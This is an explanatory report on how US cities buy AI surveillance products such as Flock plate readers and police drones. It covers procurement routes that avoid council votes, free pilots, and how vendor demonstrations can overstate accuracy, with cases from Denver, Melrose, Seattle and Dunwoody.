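# How Cities Buy AI Surveillance Products and How Vendor Demonstrations Influence the Decision

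## What cities buy and who takes part in the decision

US cities buy much of their policing technology from private companies. The products include cameras that read licence plates, microphones that detect gunfire, scanners that search visitors for weapons, software that matches faces, and platforms that combine all of these. The vendor, the company that sells or leases the product, usually demonstrates it to officials before they buy. The demonstration may be live, recorded, simulated or just a set of slides. Few of the officials who rely on it can check it themselves.

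City councils typically approve a subscription. In September 2026, the council of Carrollton, Texas, approved a three-year contract for 82 plate-reading cameras from Flock Safety, according to WBAP's *Carrollton Council Renews Flock Camera Contract Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026). Under such contracts, the city pays for hardware and for access to software that the vendor hosts and continues to revise after the vote.

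The council's vote fixes the price and the term, but much less of what the cameras will do by the third year, because both the vendor and the police can change the system's settings. These changes can tighten or loosen the system. Colwell, in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, told the company's police customers that since December 2025 Flock has required them to choose an offence type before they run any search. The police oversight board of the City of Berkeley (2026) reported that Flock had switched on, without notice, a setting that let federal agencies search the plate data of Mountain View, California, and that the city's police had discovered it.

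### The products

A licence plate reader is a camera, usually on a roadside pole, that photographs passing vehicles and stores the time and place for later searches. Machine learning turns the picture of a plate into text and classifies the vehicle by make, model and colour, so officers can search for a car without knowing its plate. After the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence had only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they searched 30 days of records from more than 70 cameras, found that the car had passed 14 times, and got its plate number. The same cameras can also compare each plate with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alert officers at once. A misread is more serious in an alert than in a later search, because an officer may stop the wrong driver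 within minutes.

Gunshot detection relies on microphones spread over a neighbourhood. When several record the same bang, software locates it from the differences in arrival time, and a trained classifier separates likely gunfire from fireworks or a backfiring engine. The best-known vendor is SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, whose staff also listen to recordings before an alert goes to police.

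Weapons scanners come in two forms. Walk-through scanners have pillars that generate a weak electromagnetic field, which metal objects disturb as visitors pass between them. Software trained on many such disturbances estimates whether the object is a gun or a set of keys, so people don't have to empty their pockets. The other type runs object-recognition software on ordinary security cameras to look for guns in plain view, so it cannot find one under a coat.

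Face recognition software uses a neural network to convert a photograph of a face into a long list of numbers. The network is trained so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The software then compares this list with those of the faces in a gallery, such as a set of booking photographs, and returns the closest candidates. If the person is not in the gallery, every candidate returned is the wrong person, and only a similarity threshold or a careful investigator will keep them out of the case.

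A real-time crime centre is a police office or a software platform that combines camera feeds, licence plate data and emergency calls on one screen. Its video search uses machine learning, and in some products it lets an officer follow one person from camera to camera. The law professor Andrew Ferguson, quoted in NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026), considers these combined systems a far greater privacy concern than plate readers alone, though they have drawn almost no large protests.

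Police increasingly use drones as "first responders". A drone waits in a dock, flies to the address of an emergency call and streams video, often before officers arrive. Software handles much of the flying and can keep the camera on a moving person or car.

A council that approves one of these products will probably be offered the others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes much of this technology, describes vendors pressing departments to lock in a price for a whole bundle. SoundThinking told investors in its 2024 annual report that such cross-selling makes customer relationships "even stickier". Buying from one vendor does have a practical advantage, because tools from the same maker are easier to connect, and Motorola Solutions advertises its range on that basis. Flock confirmed to Gioino that more than half of its new revenue now comes from products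 other than plate readers.

### The people

The police department uses the product. It wants leads, faster responses and relief for short-staffed shifts, and it knows from daily work where a tool would help. Kevin Faller, the police chief of Melrose, Massachusetts, told councillors about a hit-and-run in which witnesses could describe only a silver or grey minivan. He believed the case would probably have gone unsolved without plate readers (Putnam, 2026, *City Council Discusses Police Use of Flock Cameras in Public Hearing*). But Faller relied on Flock's documentation to explain who could search the city's images, and even the best-informed buyers often have no source except the vendor for what happens on the vendor's servers.

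Sales staff are best placed to know how the product has performed in other cities, including where it failed, and their income depends on cities signing and renewing contracts. Government affairs staff deal with elected officials, answering a council's questions, supplying material for hearings and lobbying on state bills. Because both groups choose which examples to present, the buyer can end up with a selective picture even if no one lies.

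City administrators work between the police and the council. In many American cities, an appointed city manager runs the departments and decides what goes on the council's agenda, and wants items that fit the budget and pass without trouble. The purchasing office knows the rules on competition and wants a file that will survive an audit or a rival vendor's complaint. Its review can establish that the paperwork is in order, but not that the product works. Technology staff understand networks, security and how a new system will connect to old ones, but they seldom have the time or the test data to measure its accuracy.

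Council members weigh the purchase against everything else the city needs, usually based on a staff report and a presentation. They want less crime but don't want to be responsible for a scandal. In Melrose, councillor John Obremski told Faller that the mistrust was "with the company itself" and not with the department. Residents know what living under the cameras is like and what they fear from them, but they tend to speak last and briefly. In 404 Media's *What Happened When Flock Came to My Town*, a reporter describes trying to speak in Irmo, South Carolina, the town of about 12,000 where the reporter lives. Each speaker had three minutes, and the reporter, who had prepared three pages, ran out of time. The council voted for 22 more cameras, which will bring the total to 33.

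The police often know a product long before the council does, partly because a department has to find out whether a tool is useful before it asks for money. Vendors' sales methods also contribute. According to EFF, a department that already buys from a company is much more likely to get a free trial of its next product, and vendors also help departments apply for grants. Small contracts may not need a separate council vote. Melrose's police signed with Flock in 2020 and pay $3,000 a year, too little to require the council's specific approval. By the time councillors questioned the police chief, Faller, in the autumn of 2026, the cameras were part of ordinary police work. It is harder for a council to refuse to keep a tool already in use than to reject a new one, and Faller argued that it would be a disservice "to take away a tool that I think is working successfully".

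City councils sometimes share the decision with other bodies or have no say in it. Texas officials told Simpson that many of the contracts residents complained about were outside their jurisdiction (*Flock cameras face growing community backlash in Texas*, 2026). West Hollywood, California, has no police force and relies on the county sheriff. A lawyer Gioino interviewed suggested that this may have made the city's council hesitate to drop cameras the sheriff's office had come to depend on.

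### What accuracy means for a buyer

Most of these products raise alerts, and three measures describe how good the alerts are. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The invented counts below are for a weapons scanner at the door of a public building.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
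|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carrying a weapon | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not carrying a weapon | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

The scanner detects 18 of 20 armed visitors, a sensitivity of 90 percent. It also flags 499 of 9,980 unarmed visitors, a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Only 18 of its 517 alerts are therefore correct, a precision of about 3.5 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two percentages even though about 28 of every 29 alerts would be wrong. Precision is low because so few visitors are armed that even a 5 percent false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If only 2 visitors in 10,000 were armed, the same scanner would still raise about 500 false alarms, and its precision would fall below half a percent.

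Precision therefore depends on the place as well as the product, and a figure from one city may not apply in another. The other two measures can also change with local conditions, such as dirty plates, streets that echo, and pupils carrying laptops that a scanner may mistake for something else. Some figures are hard to obtain anywhere. A city can send officers to every gunshot alert and record what they find, although an empty street does not prove that nobody fired. It is much less likely to be able to count the shots that the microphones missed.

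A demonstration, by contrast, shows that something can happen once. Suppose a salesperson carries a training pistol through the scanner ten times and the alarm sounds every time. A scanner that catches only 74 percent of weapons would still pass that trial about one time in twenty, even if the conditions matched daily use, which they rarely do. Because the salesperson carries the pistol every time, the trial can't measure false alarms, which would require scanning many ordinary visitors.

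A small error rate matters when a system reads many plates. Flock says its cameras read 20 billion a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026). If one reading in ten thousand were wrong, there would be two million errors a month. Most would match no wanted car and do no harm, but cities have to allow for the rest when they buy the system.

### The market and the dispute in late 2026

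Flock says its technology operates in more than 6,000 communities. Its customers include police, shops and homeowners' associations. Gioino reports that the company passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue in the first half of 2026, and investors valued it at more than $8 billion in April. Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada sell competing plate readers. NPR cites a count by DeFlock of more than 130,000 plate-reading cameras nationwide. DeFlock campaigns against the cameras and collects sightings of them from volunteers.

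Opposition grew quickly. In February 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported that at least 30 localities had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled contracts since the start of 2025. By the end of August, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company since 2021, 90 of them in August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The two totals are not directly comparable, because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and non-renewals and covers a longer period. Even the larger total is under 4 percent of the communities that Flock claims, though this comparison is rough because Flock also has private customers. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told Gioino in August that the company was gaining customers at ten times the rate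 it was losing them.

Critics object to warrantless tracking, to the use of local data for immigration enforcement, and to officers who looked up current or former partners. Supporters can point to cases like Brown University and to second thoughts in Austin, Texas, which ended its contract in June 2025. In May 2026, Mayor Kirk Watson said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree sooner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

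State governments also began acting against plate readers at the end of the summer. Florida revoked every permit for them on state highways, days after Texas froze funding for Flock cameras (Constantin 2026, *Florida orders Flock cameras off its state highways*). By late September, Texas agencies had unplugged at least 900 cameras (Runnels 2026, *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*). Local renewal votes were split. Carrollton kept its cameras, while the council of Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 in November against renewing, after dozens of residents had urged it to leave Flock (Matos 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). Opposition has also extended to another vendor, Motorola, whose replacement contract Albany, California, turned down (Aleksey 2026, *Flock is out*).

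On December 2, 2026, Flock announced that it would lay off 28 percent of its staff. DiRienzo (2026) writes in *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* that the company's leaders were trying to manage costs after slower growth. Gibbs (2026), in *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*, quotes an email in which the founders called the past year the "most challenging" they had faced.

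Most documentation of these purchases comes from the United States. Policing there is local, so thousands of governments buy separately, and many do so in public meetings and under public-records laws that let reporters obtain contracts and emails. Much of the newest evidence concerns only Flock, and findings about its contracts and software may not apply to its competitors, whose products have had far less scrutiny.

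## How a purchase reaches or avoids a council vote

Cities buy AI products under the same rules they use to buy office furniture and school buses. Under these rules, purchases that spend large sums of the city's own money get the closest scrutiny. A surveillance product that costs little, or that someone else pays for, can therefore go into service without a council vote.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules work according to city employees. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each, and compared their answers with purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Recruitment began with the researchers' professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Most interviewees worked in technology departments and none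 in a police department. The questions covered all kinds of AI, from chatbots to gunshot detection. The study is good evidence of where city staff lose sight of a purchase, but it can't show what share of police technology is bought through each route.

### The competitive purchase, step by step

A competitive purchase begins when a department describes what it needs. Police who want to find stolen cars sooner can state that goal and let vendors propose a method. If they have recently watched a demonstration, they may instead list the features they saw, which favours the vendor who showed them. This is also the time to record how many stolen cars officers already recover, because without that figure nobody can later work out what the cameras added.

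The city then publishes a request for proposals, a public invitation for vendors to compete for a contract with stated requirements. The city can require vendors to give error rates and describe the tests behind them. Some cities in the study take questions from a fact sheet on training data, test conditions and measured performance by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Staff often struggle to use the answers. A privacy manager in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked for performance figures without knowing what a good figure would be. Vendors also measure their products on their own data, so a city can't safely compare one vendor's figures with another's. Some vendors refuse to answer, citing intellectual property.

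Next, evaluators score the written proposals. In one city, ten employees rated each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its team's qualifications and its project plan, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. An evaluator can give high marks on both criteria without any measurement of the product. The demonstration could test the product, since the committee has the vendor's claims in writing and can ask to see them reproduced. But officials may have already seen other demonstrations. The interviewees described sales representatives whose pitches had already shaped what officials in their cities believed AI could do.

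The city and the chosen vendor then negotiate a contract. The city can still ask for an acceptance test, which the delivered product must pass before the city pays in full. After signing, it has much less leverage. The cities in the study had to sign before they could use software that vendors kept behind a paywall. Three employees later regretted terms they had negotiated before any harm appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract entitled it to five support calls.

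Some cities require the council to approve every contract, and others let staff complete a purchase without a council vote. When the council votes, it usually sees a staff report recommending a single vendor. Members can ask for the scores, the written answers and the conditions of the demonstration, but if they reject the contract, staff may have to start again.

At renewal, the city can use records from its own streets, if someone has kept them. Staff in one city wanted to know whether their gunshot detection system was still effective. The vendor didn't give them its own evaluations or a method for evaluating the system, so they devised their own measures. Many other interviewees thought monitoring was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report poor results to a customer who is about to renew.

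These checks can stop a bad purchase only if the person making them has the authority to block it. One technology director rejected a product after its vendor called basic performance information proprietary. She could do so because city policy required her review. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when products failed their standards. One city did not require departments such as the police to consult its technology staff.

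### Purchases without a competition

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competition. They base this on interviews and did not count contracts, but the routes their interviewees described are common in American local government.

A sole-source purchase skips competition on the grounds that only one vendor can meet the need, which is sometimes true. If a drone must send its video straight into the evidence system a department already uses, only one supplier may be suitable. For the same reason, each product a city buys from a company makes the next sole-source purchase from that company easier to justify. In December 2025, Farrah, the deputy police chief of Fresno, California, asked the council to award Axon a sole-source agreement of about $234,000 (*Actions pertaining to the Fresno Police Department's technology contract with Axon Enterprises*,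 2025). The request covered three drones and up to $205,000 from a police foundation. The purchase might have escaped attention elsewhere, since there was no competition and most of the money came from outside the city. It came before the council because California law requires a city's governing body to approve police purchases of military equipment, which included these drones.

A city can also add products to a contract it already holds. In December 2025, the Dallas council approved a $120.6 million amendment to the city's contract with Axon that included its first-responder drones among other products, according to DroneXL (2026). Sometimes there is no amendment to vote on. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had added AI features to software already under contract and would not let the city opt out.

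In cooperative purchasing, a city buys under a contract that another public body or a purchasing association has already negotiated. This can save a town with one purchasing officer months of work and get it a better price than it could get alone. But cities that "piggyback" this way often do not renegotiate, so they miss the chance to add their own terms on accuracy or data. Any test results from the first buyer also may not hold on their streets.

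Even when a contract goes to the council, members may not discuss it. Councils put routine items on a consent agenda and approve them all in a single vote. This keeps meetings manageable, and a member who notices a contract can normally ask to consider it separately. EFF (2025) cites Arti Walker-Peddakotla, who argues that vendors deliberately hide the political nature of surveillance purchases by placing them on consent agendas. This can also happen without anyone intending it, because a clerk who sorts items by cost and routine will treat a small camera contract like a photocopier lease.

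### Contracts below the spending threshold

Most purchasing rules set a sum below which staff can buy without a competition, a council vote or both. One procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these thresholds exist to "triage risk", with the largest contracts treated as the riskiest. That works well for goods whose main risk is wasted money, but less well for a camera system, where a small contract can bring a city into a large network.

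In Melrose, the limit is $10,000 a year, so the $3,000 Flock contract passes as part of a general category in the annual budget, as Putnam explains. If the price has not changed since 2020, the city has spent about $18,000 without reaching the limit, because each year counts separately. The contract covers three cameras, but the police share the data with 89 other Massachusetts agencies, even after shortening the list. The council held a hearing because four councillors sponsored an informational order, which obliges city employees to answer questions but leads to no decision. Councillors still had some influence without a vote, as the police cut the time they keep images from 30 days to 14 after hearing from them and from residents.

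Denver's limit is much higher, at $500,000, and the dispute there was over a contract the council had already rejected. In 2024, the city installed 111 Flock cameras at 70 intersections for an eight-month pilot. GovTech's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers* describes what happened when the pilot ended, and EFF gives the price of the rejected extension.

| Date | Contract | Price | Decision |
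|---|---|---:|---|
| May 2025 | Two more years with Flock | $666,000 | Council rejected it, 12–0 |
| Summer 2025 | Flock until October | Just under $500,000 | Mayor's office approved it |
| October 2025 | Flock until March 2026 | $0 | Mayor's office approved it |
| March 2026 | One year with Axon, 50 cameras | $150,000 | Council approved it, 7–6 |

The unanimous vote in May was less of a confrontation than it looks, because Mayor Mike Johnston's office had withdrawn its support for the extension after a backlash from residents and asked the council to reject it. Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025) reports that the office also said it would keep the pilot running while a task force gathered public feedback. Council members could therefore have expected the pilot to continue in some form, but they had much less reason to expect a new contract priced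 just below the amount that would have required their approval.

The October extension avoided a vote more completely because it was free. Five months of service would have cost about $139,000 at the price the council had rejected, which works out to $3,000 per camera per year. Flock also accepted new terms, including a $100,000 penalty for each instance of sharing Denver's data with federal agencies. The mayor's policy director, Tim Hoffman, defended these safeguards, and his office described the extension as a pilot period, according to CBS News. The cameras had already been running since the previous year.

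Some council members supported Mayor Johnston. Kevin Flynn said the system had "already proved its worth" and was satisfied with the added protections. Another member told Denver7 that plate readers helped make up for a shortage of officers in her district, whichever company supplied them. But nine of the thirteen members wrote to the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, asking him not to sign the extension. CBS News reports that they accused the mayor of deliberately evading their oversight by breaking the city's contracting rules.

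O'Brien refused to sign for a different reason. He objected to the risk to residents' personal data and to the city's potential liability, while other officials insisted that the agreement was valid, according to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*. By then the mayor's office had opened a competition, with a request for proposals that the ACLU of Colorado (2026) dates to February 13, 2026. Eleven days later Johnston announced that Axon would replace Flock, as Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026) reports. Axon already had a new five-year, $27 million contract for the city's body cameras and Tasers.

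At $150,000, the Axon contract was well below the threshold, but this time the mayor's office said the council would have to approve it. The threshold had given Johnston a way to avoid a vote, but after months of criticism he evidently thought it wiser to hold one. The council received the contract on March 13, only five days before the committee vote, according to a letter in which Denver Surveillance Task Force members and community organizations called Axon's plate readers untested. Council member Sarah Parady argued that approving the contract before passing an ordinance would leave decisions about expansion to the mayor and the police. The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) reports that the city removed the Flock cameras on the day of the vote, and that Hoffman promised no additional cameras for a year.

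### Grants and gifts

Outside money weakens the council's main source of control, its power over the budget. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016), a law review article on federal grants to local police, describes the best-documented cases. Congress greatly expanded these grants after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to get local help in preventing terrorism. Two Homeland Security programmes alone awarded $18.3 billion between 2003 and 2014. Few grant programmes recorded what share went on surveillance, but 113 state and local governments bought plate readers through a Justice Department programme in its 2012 programme year. In Crump's cases, the grant laws did not require elected officials to take part in choosing the equipment.

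In 2008 the Seattle council passed an ordinance authorising its police chief to accept about $3.6 million, mainly to train first responders for terrorist attacks. The ordinance did not mention a drone, but in 2010 the police spent about $82,500 of the grant on one. Council members learned of it from the news two years later, after EFF had sued the federal aviation regulator for records of drone flights. "We didn't even know we owned drones," council member Nick Licata said. The drone was loud, stayed up for about ten minutes and had a camera no better than an ordinary point-and-click model. Crump thought it posed little threat to civil liberties and was of little use to the police. Yet residents were so angry about the secrecy that the mayor ended the programme in 2013. Seattle gave the drone to Los Angeles, where public opposition kept the police from flying it.

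Seattle's second purchase did go to a vote. In May 2012 the council unanimously accepted nearly $5 million in port security money for a wireless "mesh" network that would link 30 cameras and give emergency crews a backup when phone networks failed. Police officials told members that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline. Police also put some in residential parts of downtown with no port facilities. Bruce Harrell, who chaired the public safety committee and generally supported the police, complained that oversight was "not a twenty questions game". The mayor stopped the network before the police activated it, and any chance of activating it later ended when reporters found that it could also track any device searching for a wi-fi signal.

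San Diego's elected representatives were only vaguely aware that a regional agency under their supervision had used a federal grant to build and deploy a face recognition system. City staff in Oakland, California, were much more open, but this made little difference at first. In 2010 they asked the council to approve a federally funded centre that would combine surveillance feeds from across the city. The council approved the plan unanimously after a two-minute review, and no resident objected. People understood what the centre could do only when staff returned in 2013 for more money, and the council then restricted it to the port area.

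Crump chose these cities because journalists or campaigners had exposed a purchase there and left extensive records. The cases cannot show how often grants have this effect, or that the police would have consulted the council if the money had been local. They do show that a council can approve a purchase without understanding it. Seattle's council approved a misleading description of the mesh network, and Oakland's approved a full description that its members did not understand.

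Grants let cities buy equipment they could not otherwise afford, but difficulties often arise when the grant ends. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant paid for the whole first year of a Flock system, after which the city owed roughly $39,000 a year, according to EFF. A council that waits for the first local bill will be deciding whether to remove working cameras, so the grant application is a better time to object. In September 2026, St. Paul's council withdrew a request for a $200,000 federal grant to expand police drones after members and residents raised concerns (MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026)).

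Private gifts raise the same problem. The billionaire Chris Larsen donated $9.4 million for San Francisco's real-time crime centre, and EFF regards such gifts as a way for wealthy donors to set police priorities without public agreement. A city that needs the equipment may reasonably answer that refusing the money would not make its streets safer, but it can still review the gifts it accepts. One manager told Johnson and colleagues that her city sends everything involving a vendor, including donations, through central review and attaches a contract and a defined scope of work.

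### How a free pilot becomes a purchase

A pilot is a time-limited trial in the buyer's own city. A free pilot falls below any spending threshold. EFF, drawing on a report by the research groups Taraaz and the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience, calls this the "pilot loophole". During the trial, officers learn the system, build it into their routines and collect cases in which it helped. When the vendor asks for payment, the item goes to the council as a "continuation of service". A member who votes no may have to defend that vote when a later crime goes unsolved.

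Denver's police began a free trial of two Skydio drones in mid-October 2025, at the height of the argument over the plate readers. Denver7's *Denver police quietly launch drones as first-responders in program to fight crime* reports that council member Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez, who sat on the city's surveillance task force, first heard of the trial from the station's reporters. The department therefore had a case for keeping the drones before some council members knew about them. By December 8 the drones had answered 215 calls. The police said that the drones had arrived first more than 80 percent of the time, and that in over 30 percent of calls the pilots had found no need to send a patrol. They also said that 95 percent of flights had given officers critical information, a figure based on the pilots' own assessment.

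The police had also signed up for a trial of Flock's drones, which EFF says was to run through August 2026. The department should learn more from testing two rival products in the same city than from two sales presentations, and it had no licence fee to pay for either. It said it would not use the Flock drones' plate-reading capability during the trial, according to CBS News, and was preparing a public dashboard of flights. But it could have taken all these steps after telling the council. In neighbouring Commerce City, the council voted to approve a drone contract with another vendor, Paladin, at $150,000 a year, Governing reports.

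A free trial still uses public resources. Fort Worth, Texas, pays nothing for its one-year trial of Flock drones, but it assigned a team of ten to the two aircraft (GovTech, *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police 'Eyes in the Sky'*, 2026). When police chief Eddie Garcia announced the programme, he described a long-term vision of drones in all six patrol divisions (DroneLife, 2026). A department that has committed staff and announced its ambitions will find it harder to report that a trial failed.

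Vendors may also keep a service running after a city has decided not to pay. According to EFF, police in Fall River, Massachusetts, declined to fund ShotSpotter's gunshot detection, which cost $90,000 a year and often raised false alarms, but kept using it when the company offered it for free. A working installation keeps a future sale possible for the company, and police may think even a flawed system is worth having at no charge.

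Trials can also help a city reject a product. In 2008 Seattle agreed to put cameras in three more parks for 21 months to test their effect on crime. The city auditor found no evidence that they reduced it, and the council had the cameras taken down, as Crump recounts. Oceanside, California, is adding two drones after a pilot that halved response times for its most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). A city can check a figure like that against its own dispatch records, which it could not do with a recorded sales demonstration. How informative a pilot is depends on its design, especially on whether someone with no stake in the sale judges the results.

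The outcome also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Austin's Flock pilot had an end date, and the city let it expire on July 1, 2025. EFF presents this as a political judgement by a city whose residents rejected a network used for immigration enforcement. Austin's mayor later had second thoughts, but the case shows that a city can withdraw from a system its police already use. Denver's first pilot also had an end date, but the mayor extended the service on his own authority. Other contracts continue unless the city opts out. An order form held by the City of Everett, Washington, charges $50,000 at signing and $450,000 in the second year. Everett can opt out without penalty during an initial period. After that, it can leave only on grounds the contract allows, so missing the deadline in effect commits the city to spending $500,000.

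Councils have begun to treat the pilot itself as the purchase decision. In July 2026 Minneapolis considered a free 75-day trial of Skydio drones, and residents submitted 165 pages of testimony against it. The council split 6–6, which blocked the trial, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). In October the Los Angeles council voted on a pilot of Axon plate readers that the city's police commission had approved. *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (Rainey, 2026) reports that nine of the fifteen members, a majority, voted to send the agreement back, but doing so required ten votes, so the pilot went ahead.

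## How a sales demonstration is put together

Police, and often the council too, have usually seen a product demonstrated before it reaches a pilot or a contract. Whoever prepares the demonstration decides in advance most of what can happen in it. Wagner and Capucciati (1996) described this work in *Demo or Die*. They were designers at the software company SunSoft, and the demonstration they built was "primarily a marketing tool, not a product". It ran on the technology it advertised, but customers who got the technology would not get the demonstration's story and visual design.

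Sociologists have compared technology demonstrations to the public experiments of Robert Boyle and Michael Faraday, and to theatre. The demonstrator plays the part of a user, so the audience watches a real machine in an imaginary workplace. *The Misrepresentation of Use in Technology Demonstrations* (Smith, 2004) concerns how demonstrations misrepresent a product's use, which is the important issue for a city. When a council member watches someone find a car in ten seconds, the search is real, but the same result in practice depends on an officer being free to run the search, typing the right words and having a camera on the right road. The city's police department may not yet meet those conditions.

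Vendors have good reason to rehearse, since officials have little time and would learn nothing about the product from a search that failed because the meeting room's wi-fi dropped out. But the preparation that prevents such accidents can also exclude the conditions in which the product performs poorly.

### What the vendor decides in advance

The scene is the easiest part of a demonstration for a vendor to arrange. A plate reader pointed at one lane of slow traffic in daylight may read every car, and the vendor can truthfully report that result, but the buyer may need the device to work across four lanes at night. Distance matters in the same way for drones. At 40 miles an hour, a drone reaches an address half a mile from its dock in 45 seconds but takes four and a half minutes to reach one three miles away.

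The input data can make a larger difference, especially for face recognition. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers it compares. If a salesperson searches a gallery of 500 faces for someone who is not in it, a false match will appear about once in 200 searches. With the same software and a gallery of 500,000 booking photographs, each such search will return about five false matches.

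The operator matters most when a product takes instructions in ordinary language. Flock's FreeForm search lets officers describe what they are looking for, such as a blue car with yellow graffiti. A salesperson learns which descriptions return clean results, but an officer has to use the witness's description. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, an article on a website critical of the company, examined searches that a Flock-affiliated account had run on one police network. The software had rejected "crazy looking car" and "green car with trashy stickers on it", both descriptions a witness might give.

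Many detectors also have a sensitivity setting, and raising it reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Suppose a weapons scanner at its highest setting catches 95 percent of guns and flags 20 percent of unarmed visitors, while at a lower setting it catches 75 percent and flags 3 percent. In a building with 2,000 visitors a day, the high setting causes about 400 needless searches and the lower one about 60. A salesperson can demonstrate the high setting with a test gun in an empty lobby, where there is nobody else to flag. Guards facing a long queue will probably prefer the lower setting, which misses five times as many guns as the one used in the demonstration.

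The vendor also chooses when the demonstration counts as a success. In a plate search, this is usually when a picture of the car appears on the screen. For the police, success comes later, if the picture leads them to someone they would not otherwise have found. A demonstration can't show that later result, and a buyer may not notice that it is missing.

Omissions are harder to spot than any of these choices. In *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, Josh Thomas (2026), Flock's chief communications officer, describes how an employee demonstrated the filter that screens FreeForm searches. The employee searched for "Star of David", which the filter blocked, and "Cowboy hat", which it allowed. Neither search showed the filter's third response, a warning that the officer can ignore. Thomas explains elsewhere in the post that a superior then reviews the search. In the records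 that Have I Been Flocked examined, searches for cars with Trump bumper stickers drew a warning and went ahead. A buyer who had seen only the two examples could reasonably have assumed that the filter blocked political searches as well. To learn how often the filter errs, the buyer would need a long list of searches written by someone outside the company.

### The main kinds of demonstration

| Kind | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
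|---|---|---|
| Story told over slides | What the vendor claims the product did in a particular case | How often it fails to help, and whether police would have solved the case anyway |
| Staged scenario | That the product can do the task in that setting | How often it misses, and its false alarm rate |
| Recorded clip | That it worked at least once, if the footage is genuine | How many failures preceded the clip, and what the editor cut |
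| Live view of another customer's system | That the software runs on real equipment at a usable speed | What the buyer's own cameras and contract would provide |
| Field trial with staged events | The share of known events detected at the test sites | Performance elsewhere, and false alarms in an ordinary month |
| Visit to a showroom or reference city | How the equipment fits together and, in a working city, how staff use it | Results in cities that the vendor did not suggest visiting |

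Slides and recorded clips share a basic weakness in that the vendor knows how each case ended before choosing it. If each of the 6,000 communities Flock claims produced one good story a year, its sales staff would have about sixteen new ones every day, no matter how many searches had produced nothing useful. The buyer can at least check a story by asking the police department whether the camera solved the case or only confirmed what a witness had already told them.

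A staged scenario is less realistic than a clip of a real arrest, but it is slightly better evidence because it can go wrong in front of the buyer, particularly if the buyer is allowed to change something at the last minute. A council member will learn more by asking the salesperson to search for a different car, or to carry the training pistol in a bag, than by watching the planned version twice.

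Field trials of acoustic sensors can measure how many gunshots the system misses, which daily use can't. Officers fire live rounds at known places and times, so the city has a complete list of shots to check against. As with the ten trips through the weapons scanner, a perfect score on a few shots proves little, and even a hundred shots from one corner on a quiet night mostly measure how the system performs there under those conditions. If the vendor's reviewers know the schedule, they may also listen more carefully than usual. The trial provides little evidence about false alarms, because counting those requires running the sensors through weeks of fireworks, trucks and building work.

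A visit to another city lets officials talk to people who use the product every day. In March 2026, Police Chief Michael Dieppa of Chamblee, Georgia, spoke to reporters in his department's new $2 million real-time crime centre, which uses Flock's technology. "It's proven," he said, according to *Are we being watched?* (2026), an article in the Atlanta newspaper AJC. A chief whose city has spent that much has a reason to be pleased with the technology. But he also knows how long it took to install and how much it cost to connect the older cameras, and unlike a salesperson, he earns no commission. The main drawback of these visits is that officials rarely meet former customers.

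A live view of another customer's system offers some of the same realism without the travel. The salesperson logs in and opens the customer's street cameras. People on those streets become part of the sales presentation, as residents of one city near Chamblee discovered in 2026.

### Dunwoody as a demonstration city

Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, has used Flock cameras since 2019, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Dunwoody sets 'guardrails' for Flock surveillance cameras use*. Its police opened a real-time crime centre in 2024. AJC reports that the centre draws on about 80 plate readers, 30 live cameras that can zoom, roughly 130 traffic cameras and hundreds of private cameras. The private cameras include those at the Marcus Jewish Community Center of Atlanta, which has a pool, gyms and a children's gymnastics room.

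Flock used this network to show its products to other police departments. ACPC's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Dunwoody was one of several cities in the company's "demo partner program". The spokesperson said these cities had authorised selected employees to demonstrate new products and features while Flock developed them. The practice seems to have been routine. In the city's 2025 search records, Have I Been Flocked found about 294 searches of Dunwoody's network by an account called "Flock City PD - Law Enforcement Demo", with some in every month.

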